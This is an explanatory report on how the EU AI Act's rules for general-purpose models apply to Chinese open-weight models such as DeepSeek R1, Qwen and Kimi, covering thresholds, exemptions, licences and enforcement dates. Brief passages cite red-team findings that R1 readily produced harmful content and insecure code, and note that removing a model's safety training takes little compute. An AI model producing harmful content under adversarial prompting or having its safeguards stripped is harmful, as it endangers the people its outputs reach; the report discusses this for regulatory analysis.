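# How the European Commission and the EU AI Office say the AI Act applies to Chinese open-weight models

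## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and when they took effect

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have begun to apply in stages since then. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build such products. It places duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these providers through its AI Office.

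A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model outputs for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, whatever the licence permits. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own hardware, retrain it on their own data and pass on the result, so the developer no longer controls access. The AI Act uses "open-source" more narrowly. Its relief for open-source models depends on the licence and on further conditions, which not every downloadable model meets.

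Several of the best-known developers of open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous for its V3 and R1 models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes the Qwen family, and Moonshot AI, in Beijing, publishes Kimi. A European firm can run these models on its own machines without an account with the developer, which may never learn that the firm exists. A Chinese company's model can therefore run on servers across the EU even if the company has no office, staff or paying customers there.

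### Which models and which companies the Act covers

Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition applies whether the model is released as a free download or a paid service. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

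That definition includes no numerical threshold, but the European Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. Under the guidelines, a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission treats this as an indication only, so a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

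A common rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are far above 10^23 FLOP.

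Article 2(1)(a), as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are established in the Union "or in a third country", meaning any country outside the EU. The Act has no list of such countries and no separate rule for China, so it treats a developer in Hangzhou the same as one in San Francisco. It applies to either if they place a model on the EU market, and the Commission counts downloads as one way of doing that.

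### What every provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page that carries the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model, covering how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
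- Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties under the Act.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must detect and respect the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

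The same article exempts open-source models that meet its conditions from the two documentation duties. Every provider must still have a copyright policy and a training-content summary, so the exemption does not take open models out of the Act, although people often describe it that way.

Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative established in the Union, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market. The representative carries out the tasks in the mandate and must give the AI Office a copy of it on request, in an official EU language. If a Chinese company has no European office, this gives the AI Office someone in the EU to deal with. The open-source exemption can remove this requirement.

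Providers may show compliance by following a code of practice or by other means, but if they use other means, they must persuade the Commission that those are adequate. Under the Act, only following a harmonised technical standard brings a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists for general-purpose models. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

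### Models with systemic risk

The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. When the Commission announced in July 2026 the start of enforcement, it was concerned about cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

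Some of these duties fit poorly with open weights. One stated purpose of the security duty is to prevent theft of the model, but anyone can download weights that the developer has put online. Reducing risk is also harder after release, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The Act makes no allowance for either problem, and no model in this class gets the open-source exemption.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the class, one of which is based on training compute. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning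 that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model is nonetheless not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties still apply from the day the model crossed the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, performance on benchmarks and the number of registered users. The number of registered users is a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, because people who download the files and run the model privately don't register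 with anyone.

Designation could matter a good deal for Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have favoured mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion per token and is trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Such a model could perform close to the best without triggering the presumption, and would then in practice enter the class only if the Commission designated it. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the figure out of date.

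### Who supervises whom

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive competence to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out that work. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restate this exclusive competence. National regulators therefore cannot open an AI Act case against DeepSeek over its duties as a model provider.

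National authorities do most of the supervising of AI systems. If a German retailer downloads a Qwen model and builds a customer-service assistant on it, Alibaba answers to the AI Office for the model, and the retailer answers to the German authority for the assistant.

Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The AI Office therefore supervises DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's models. The amendment added the wording on corporate groups, which would suit a conglomerate like Alibaba, where one subsidiary might train the model and another might sell the app. National authorities still supervise some systems of this kind, including those in critical infrastructure and in products that already have their own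 EU safety rules. The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms. A different EU law defines that category, which has included Alibaba's marketplace AliExpress since 2023.

Member states have been slow to set up national supervision. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would act as their single contact point, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay matters less for Chinese model developers than for the European companies that build on their models, because the developers' supervisor is in Brussels. Data-protection authorities can investigate a chatbot without any power under the AI Act, because they act under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation.

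Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission acknowledges that this applies to its own July 2025 guidelines, which are not binding. But the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them, so they are still the best guide to what will happen to a provider in practice. A Chinese developer that disagrees with the Commission's reading can ignore it, but would then have to win its case before the Court.

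### The dates

| Date | What begins to apply | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers, for models new to the EU market from then on | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines | Article 113, general date of application |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |

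Under Article 113, the duties on providers of general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, but the Commission had no means under the Act of enforcing them for another twelve months. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. Point (b), as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, brings a few parts forward to August 2025, including Chapter V, which contains the duties. It leaves out Article 101, which contains the fines for model providers. It brings forward only a confidentiality article from Chapter IX, which contains the Commission's powers to investigate these providers.

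In the year before its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission expected providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines also set out a legal obligation, already in force, to notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

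The 2026 amendment did not move these dates, although its main purpose was to delay other rules in the Act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement was due to start. Because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for those in regulated products.

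The amendment does not change the duties for general-purpose models or the dates when they apply. It rewrites points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and adds a point (d), but keeps point (b) and the general date. In Article 111 it replaces paragraph 2 and adds a paragraph 4, but keeps paragraph 3, which sets the 2027 date for older models. The territorial rule in Article 2(1) is also unchanged, as are Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the duties. The only change in Chapter V is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

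Chinese companies released several open-weight models in the months before the duties began on 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 in January, Alibaba's Qwen3 in April and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July. If offering these models for download placed them on the EU market, as the Commission's general reading implies, their providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Providers of new models placed on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 had no such grace period and have faced possible fines since August 2026.

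## What Commission officials said about DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, more than six months before any of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The company presented R1 as matching OpenAI's best reasoning model at a small fraction of the cost. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17% in a day, and the next day reporters in Brussels asked the Commission about DeepSeek. Officials made only a handful of statements about the company then and over the next three months, and few of them distinguish its models from its chatbot.

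### First answers, 28 and 29 January

DeepSeek came up at the Commission's midday press briefing on 28 January 2025. The European Commission's *RESEARCH* (2025), an entry in its video archive, lists a three-minute exchange on DeepSeek with Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson for digital affairs, and a shorter follow-up. On industry, Regnier said that the race for AI was far from over and that Europe was ready to take its place in it.

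In *Italian data privacy agency probes China's DeepSeek AI*, which the broadcaster Euronews published on 29 January, Armangau reported that Regnier said the "great thing in Europe" was having the AI Act, which meant that providers' "services offered here in the EU" would respect European rules. Regnier then qualified this: "these are very early stages. I'm not talking about an investigation yet." The article doesn't say when or where he made these remarks, or what question he was answering. The most likely occasion is the Tuesday briefing, where he delivered the line about the AI race that the article also quotes. He was presumably asked whether DeepSeek complied with EU rules, or whether the Commission was looking into it.

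Irena Moozová, deputy director-general of the Commission's justice department, went a little further, telling Euronews that the Commission was examining whether DeepSeek might be breaking EU laws. She said it was committed to protecting citizens' rights "and the legislation in place". Armangau's article does not identify the laws she meant. Her department handles data protection policy, while the AI Office belongs to the digital department, and the article was mainly about an Italian privacy inquiry, so she more likely meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) than the AI Act. Her remark is compatible with Regnier's if "examining" meant a preliminary look and not a formal procedure.

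The most specific comment on the AI Act that week came from outside the Commission. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews that DeepSeek raised concerns about compliance with the Act. He stressed openness about the sources of training data, which roughly corresponds to the duty to publish a summary of training content. No Commission official mentioned that duty in connection with DeepSeek.

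### Concerns inside the AI Office

Officials were more worried in private. On the morning of 29 January, *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described an internal AI Office document obtained by the news service MLex. The office was monitoring DeepSeek closely. Its concerns included government surveillance, military applications and misuse by malicious actors. It also feared that DeepSeek would speed up the global AI race and lead competitors to compromise on safety to release new models sooner.

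The document is good evidence that the AI Office already considered DeepSeek within its remit nine days after R1 came out. It is weaker evidence of how the law applies to DeepSeek, since the office needs no legal power to monitor a company. The concerns also have little to do with the duties that every provider has, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The concern about misuse is closest to the duties for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce such risks. R1 was below the compute threshold for that class, so those duties would have applied only if the Commission had designated it.

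Unnamed European officials gave a similar account to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from mid-February 2025 or soon after, they said regulators feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies cut corners on basic safeguards to release similar small models quickly. The analysis also mentions that the Chinese government might use R1 for surveillance or military purposes. These points match the leaked document so closely that they may come from the same people or the same document, so they are weak independent confirmation.

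Early tests gave some support to the worry about safeguards. CSIS cited the American firm Enkrypt AI, which found R1 eleven times more vulnerable than OpenAI's o1 to producing harmful content and 4.5 times more vulnerable to generating insecure code. Enkrypt specialises in AI security and compliance, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Cisco and the testing firm Adversa reported similar results.

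CSIS did not assume that the Act's model rules covered R1. It expected this to be one of the AI Office's first major decisions of interpretation, and it saw two main uncertainties:

- **Whether R1 was open-source in the Act's sense.** Its licence and published weights seemed to meet the conditions in the Act's articles. But a recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, denies the exemption where a provider makes money from a model, including through certain uses of personal data. DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed such uses.
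- **Whether R1 was a new model at all.** DeepSeek had made it by further training of its earlier V3 model. Sources in the Parliament and the Council told CSIS that the lawmakers had not meant fine-tuning to trigger the full duties immediately. If R1 counted as fine-tuning, CSIS reasoned, it might escape most of the rules.

The second uncertainty matters less than CSIS suggested. V3 was also a general-purpose model developed by DeepSeek, so the company could not have named someone else as the provider of the original. The first uncertainty is harder to resolve. DeepSeek's privacy policy applies to people who use its own service, and someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately gives the company no data under that policy. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the app's terms could disqualify the weights from the exemption.

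### Spring 2025: the compute threshold and the Digital Services Act

Regnier gave his most substantial statement later, to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Out-Law's article, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, probably dates from about April 2025, since it treats a March Commission announcement as past and expects the final Code of Practice in May. Regnier's answer addressed the compute threshold for models with systemic risk, which Out-Law had apparently asked about.

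He said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had proved a developer could achieve "frontier capabilities" with less computing power. He therefore said the threshold should "be adjusted over time", as the Act provides for, and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and other capability indicators. He added that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities and was considering "the appropriate course of action in each case".

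Raising the threshold would help if too many models cross it, but it could also let more leading models fall below it. Pinsent Masons pointed out that a higher threshold would have suited the Commission's wider effort to cut regulation, while a lower one would have acknowledged what DeepSeek had done. Regnier did not say whether the threshold should go up or down. By using benchmarks and designation, the Commission can raise the threshold and still cover an efficient model that falls below it.

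The law firm Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation, but Regnier had said only that the AI Office had that option. In March the Commission had promised to clarify how it would classify models, drawing on work by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, was the most senior official to address DeepSeek, but she did so under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025) summarised her answer to a written question from members of the Parliament on 25 April. The DSA does not cover a large language model on its own, but if a platform builds in a DeepSeek model, the DSA may cover the service as a whole. The model's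 inbuilt censorship could then put the platform in breach.

Unlike Regnier's first remarks, Virkkunen's answer addressed what happens when someone else uses a DeepSeek model. She placed responsibility on the company that runs the platform. But the AI Act also gives duties to the model's developer, so her answer doesn't explain what the Act requires of DeepSeek.

### What the remarks commit the Commission to

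Regnier's assurance in January was about the future, because neither the duties for model providers nor the Commission's powers to investigate those providers had begun to apply. By saying "yet", he left a possibility open but made no promise.

Regnier spoke of "services offered here in the EU". That describes DeepSeek's chatbot well, since Europeans could reach it through a website and an app, and DeepSeek ran it on its own computers. It is a poor description of the R1 weights, which anyone could run without DeepSeek's involvement. The Act's test for a model is whether the provider has placed it on the EU market. Regnier's published remarks from January don't address whether publishing weights on a website outside the EU meets that test.

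Regnier's statement to Out-Law was more directly about the models. He discussed DeepSeek in connection with the threshold and with designation, which implied that the Act could apply to a model of this kind. But DeepSeek was offering R1 both as a download and through its own app, so it is unclear from his statement whether the Act would apply if a model were offered only as a download.

A spokesperson's answer also has little legal weight, and a provider could hardly rely on it in a dispute. Even the non-binding guidelines of July 2025 carry more weight, because the Commission has committed to following them in its enforcement and has made no such commitment about its replies to the press. Virkkunen's written answer is more considered than an oral reply, but it concerns the DSA.

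The remarks establish only that the Commission regarded the AI Act as relevant to a Chinese company's services in the EU and that the AI Office was watching that company. By spring, the Commission also accepted that DeepSeek's efficiency had exposed a weakness in a compute-based threshold.

### The Italian data protection case

While the Commission was still at "very early stages", Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to two DeepSeek companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data they collected, why and on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and what information they had used to train the system. It gave them 20 days to reply (Lewis Silkin, *DeepSeek*, 2025).

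DeepSeek replied the next day. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the companies said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their processing. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but that the website still worked and people who had already registered could still use the service. It concluded that the companies "unquestionably offer the DeepSeek service" to people in Italy. On 30 January it barred them from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened a formal investigation.

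Other authorities followed with inquiries, and by 6 February Euronews (2025) had counted requests for information in Italy, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. The Italian order was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj noted that DeepSeek did not appoint the EU representative that the GDPR requires until late May 2025. In South Korea, by contrast, the company cooperated with the regulator and restored its service within ten weeks.

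All of this concerned personal data, which reaches DeepSeek only if people use its own service. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that when someone opens an account or types into the chatbot, the data goes to servers in China without passing through a European branch. A hospital or bank that runs R1 on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek. The Italian order therefore did not prohibit anyone from downloading the weights.

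CSIS thought a broader GDPR restriction would presumably apply regardless of who provided access to the model, and would probably affect Microsoft, which had begun offering R1 on its Azure cloud. That seems doubtful, because the main objections were to DeepSeek's privacy policy and to data storage in China, and neither applies automatically to a copy that another company hosts under its own terms. Such a host would find it harder to avoid objections to the personal data in R1's training set.

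The case is only indirect evidence about the AI Act, because a national authority decided it under a law with its own test of scope, and the AI Office need not follow its reasoning. It does show that when a European regulator first approached DeepSeek, the company denied that EU law applied and withdrew from the app stores. A developer could try the same defence under the AI Act by saying that it had never entered the EU market. The Garante considered what people in Italy could actually use instead of relying on DeepSeek's declaration, and the AI Office could take a similar approach to downloads.

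Théodore Christakis, a professor of data law, asked in Armangau's article how anyone could enforce a decision against a company with no representative in Europe: "Even if they fine them, are they going to pay?" The AI Act addresses this by requiring developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, separate from the one under the GDPR, though developers of exempt open-source models don't have to.

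### Later remarks on Chinese models

As of early December 2026, no known statement by a Commission official explains how the AI Act's duties apply to DeepSeek's models, Qwen, Kimi or any other named Chinese model. Officials have spoken about Chinese open-weight models as a group, but in connection with research.

In October 2026 the Commission confirmed to Politico that its Joint Research Centre was testing Chinese open-weight models. According to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relayed the story, Commission spokesperson Maciej Berestecki said the tests were part of a wider study that also covered leading American and European systems. The study examines the models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The centre runs them on its own secure computers and had not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. Berestecki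 added that the Commission did not plan to use the models in its daily work.

A second Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus. Juhan Lepassaar, director of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said it was separately testing "a couple" of Chinese open-weight models. In Stanciuc's account, none of these officials linked the tests to the developers' duties under the AI Act. The AI Office could still use the results if it ever considered designating a Chinese model, since designation depends on capabilities, which the Joint Research Centre can measure without the developer's cooperation.

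## What the July 2025 guidelines mean for a Chinese developer that releases weights

The European Commission published its fullest account of who has to comply, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), two weeks before the duties for model providers began. It wrote the guidelines after a public consultation in April and May, and showed member states a version on 30 June. On 18 July it approved only the content of a draft. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), now offers the text in all 24 official languages. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may amend or withdraw them. It will base its enforcement on them but will judge each case individually.

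The guidelines do not mention China, and the Commission has not publicly applied their tests to any named Chinese model. Every conclusion here about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent is therefore an inference from general rules.

### Whether the model is general-purpose

Almost any well-known Chinese language model passes the 10^23 FLOP threshold. To justify that figure, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters each, without naming them. Three of the eight are almost certainly Alibaba's. One has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the figures Alibaba published for its smallest Qwen3 model, and its estimated training compute is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The other two match a small Qwen2.5 model and the second-smallest Qwen3 model.

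So a model small enough to run on a phone can meet the indicator. Its developer could still argue that it lacks the required generality, but the Commission expects such exceptions to be rare. The Commission's examples are models that do one thing, such as transcribing speech or increasing image resolution.

### Who the provider is and how a free download reaches the market

Chinese developers mostly publish weights on Hugging Face, a repository run by an American company, and on Alibaba's ModelScope. Under the guidelines, if one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider. DeepSeek would therefore be the provider of the weights it uploads, and Hugging Face would not.

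"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market", so a free download can count. The commercial condition might exempt a hobbyist or a university group, but DeepSeek would struggle to rely on it because it sells access to the same models through an API.

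A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face could argue that it has not placed the model "on the Union market" because it never aimed at Europe. Hugging Face serves the whole world, and the Commission does not say that a worldwide upload automatically counts as an upload for the EU. The argument would do little to help DeepSeek, because the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when it powers a chatbot available in the EU through a website or an app in the app stores, and DeepSeek has offered both. The question is more open for a developer that only publishes weights.

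A Chinese model can reach the EU inside another company's product. If a company in Singapore downloads the model, builds an assistant on it and sells the assistant in France, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market too, and by default the Chinese developer is the model's provider. The Commission's stated aim is that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act.

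### Excluding the EU

Under the passage usually cited as paragraph 56, a developer is not the model's provider if it has made clear beyond doubt that nobody may supply or use the model in the EU, or build it into products meant for sale there. If a company still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

The Chinese internet group Tencent appears to be trying to exclude the EU market through its community licence for the Hunyuan models. The licence grants rights worldwide except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and it is hard to see how the exclusion could be clearer. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for R1, has no territorial limit. DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it had not entered the Italian market, but this would probably not count as an exclusion either, because the statement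 concerned the company's own service and did not change the public licence.

A European company that takes over the provider's role would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content for a model whose training data it has never seen. The Commission limits the duties of companies that modify a model to the modification itself, but it states no such limit for companies that take over the provider's role for a model excluded from the EU. Using Hunyuan in the EU would also breach Tencent's licence, so in practice the exclusion mostly deters companies from using the model there.

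The guidelines' passage on excluding the EU concerns models built into someone else's product. The Commission does not say whether a licence clause is enough when people in the EU can still download the files directly. A regulator might also want the developer to block downloads if it looked at what Europeans can actually use, as the Italian authority did with DeepSeek's website.

### When a company that modifies the weights becomes a provider

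Companies often retrain open weights on their own data. The Commission regards such a company as a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate below, so a modifier would need about a third of that, 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to reach the threshold. That would mean training all the active parameters on almost five trillion more tokens, far more than a bank or retailer uses when it adapts a model to its own documents.

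If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. For a model the size of V3, the lower threshold corresponds to training on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 1/33 of the threshold based on V3's actual compute. A Chinese developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore leave companies that modify its models facing a much lower threshold.

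DeepSeek has been a downstream modifier too. Alongside R1 it released several smaller models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. The fine-tuning made those models much better at mathematical reasoning, using a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the originals. Under the one-third indicator, DeepSeek would not be their provider. This is the best objection to the indicator, because it shows that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Removing a model's safety training can take even less compute. The Commission could still apply its underlying test of whether the change is significant, but a company that stays well below one third has good reason to think it won't be treated as the provider.

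The European Commission says few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". A modifier whose changes do meet it has to document only those changes, and its copyright policy and training-content summary have to cover only the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the obligations for such models.

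### The open-source exemption

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the author and to redistribute the model under the same or comparable terms, as well as narrow, proportionate safety restrictions. It rejects licences limited to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, separate licences for particular commercial uses, and "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds".

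R1's MIT licence should easily meet the guidelines' licence conditions, because it lets people use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen3 is longer but equally permissive on these points.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is less certain to qualify. It is the MIT licence with an added requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2" in their interface. The Commission allows licences to require credit but rules out restrictions triggered by scale, and this requirement could be read as either. It seems closer to a credit requirement, because the Commission's example of a scale restriction is having to obtain a further licence, which Moonshot does not ask for. However, displaying a name in a major product's interface is more demanding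 than including a line in a text file.

Alibaba's older licence for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fails much more clearly. It requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which is almost exactly the case the Commission describes.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also not monetise the model. Charging for access would disqualify it, and so would a dual licence that is free for academics but paid for businesses. The developer may still sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features, as long as the model itself remains free to use. DeepSeek's paid API should therefore not disqualify R1, since anyone can run the weights without it.

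The guidelines also largely answer the question about personal data that CSIS raised in early 2025. If accessing or using a model requires the processing of personal data, the Commission treats that processing like payment, unless it serves only the model's security. People can get DeepSeek's weights without using its chatbot, so on that reading the chatbot's privacy terms do not disqualify the weights.

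Lastly, the developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities, its limitations and what others need to build it into a product. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish technical reports and model pages that cover much of this. Whether they describe limitations fully enough has to be judged case by case.

If a model qualifies for the open-source exemption, its developer is free of both documentation duties and needs no authorised representative in the EU for that model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, as the European Commission explains, open weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. For a Chinese company with no European office, having to appoint a representative is probably the most important consequence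 of losing the exemption. The exemption applies to individual models rather than companies, so Alibaba could need no representative for Qwen3 but still need one for a closed model that it sells in the EU.

If a model with MIT-licensed weights entered the systemic-risk class, its developer would owe both sets of documentation, a representative and the safety duties.

### How close Chinese models come to the systemic-risk threshold

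The Commission also uses the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, but it offers the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Putting the total into the formula gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the systemic-risk threshold. Using the active parameters gives a third of the threshold:

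6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The second calculation is almost certainly right, although the Commission has not explicitly said so for mixture-of-experts models. Its general method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations actually performed in each pass, and inactive parameters add almost none.

The Commission's other method, based on hardware, gives a rough check. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3. For a similar Nvidia chip, the Commission's example assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. Under those assumptions, V3 would have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is higher than the first method's estimate, probably because real utilisation was below 50%, but it is still only half the threshold.

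For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. The compute for both the original and the additional training counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
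| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), including K2 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 59% |

These estimates use the developers' own figures and cover only the main training runs. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. It does not count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of separate reward models.

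Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The compute used to train the parent model does not count toward the new model's total, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ, but the compute used to generate the outputs does if the data is not public. This is unlikely to change the result for V3. Generating text takes about a third as much compute per token as training on it, so a model of V3's size would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens to use up the compute V3 has left below the threshold.

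A provider whose model is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission or follow the safety duties unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission has had this power since August 2025 but is not publicly known to have used it on a Chinese model. According to the same European Commission list, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated, which matters for Chinese developers that promote their models for agent work. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest and must give new reasons.

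As far as is publicly known, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating it. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. Nine months later, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

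### Updates to older models and the 2027 deadline

In the guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from its own large pre-training run as one model, even if the versions have different names. The model's lifecycle begins with that run, the main one that builds its general abilities.

This settles CSIS's doubt about whether R1 was a new model: on the Commission's reading, R1 and V3 are one model.

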